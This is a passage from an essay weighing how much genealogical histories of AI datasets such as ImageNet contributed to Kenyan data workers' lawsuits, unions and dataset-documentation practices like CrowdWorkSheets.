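There is no evidence that a genealogy of data brought about any of these lawsuits or unions. It is unlikely in the earliest case, because Motaung was trying to organise Sama's moderators in 2019, a year before Denton and colleagues proposed their method. Workers provided the testimony, journalists published it, and lawyers such as Mutemi took it to court. Scholars may have helped with the notice to Teleperformance, which Martial says drew on academic research, though he does not say which research. Studies of working conditions seem more likely to have helped there than a history of ImageNet.

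The genealogical work most clearly influenced dataset documentation, which also influenced it. *Datasheets for Datasets* came first, and Emily Denton and colleagues endorsed it in 2020. Two years later, Denton and Razvan Amironesei, who had worked on the genealogies, helped write *CrowdWorkSheets*. Its questions about who annotators are and what they can say to a client follow naturally from the complaint that ImageNet's creators had left these things out. So genealogists helped produce something practical, though it is addressed to dataset makers and depends on their cooperation.

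The research is linked to organising through the people involved. Alex Hanna worked on both the ImageNet study and the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR set up before it helped to found Data Workers United. This overlap does not show that the study led to the Inquiry, whose acknowledged sources are Marx's questionnaire and Miceli's fieldwork.

Data workers also tell their own histories. Koebler reports that a speaker named Angela told a meeting of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, "You can't understand where you're positioned if you don't understand your history". She compared the technology companies to the British company that had ruled East Africa. The comparison is loose, as is Crawford and Paglen's comparison of UTKFace to apartheid. But she was using history to persuade people that their position was neither natural nor permanent, and at the meeting they could join an organisation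 and try to change it.

A more careful history could help in court. Meta never formally employed the moderators in Nairobi, and the Kenyan cases will test whether it can therefore avoid responsibility for them. A genealogist could investigate how technology companies came to separate the client from the employer, who wanted that separation and what alternatives they rejected. Such a study would need internal contracts, instructions and emails to be useful to a judge, and these are much harder to get than the slides ImageNet's creators put online.
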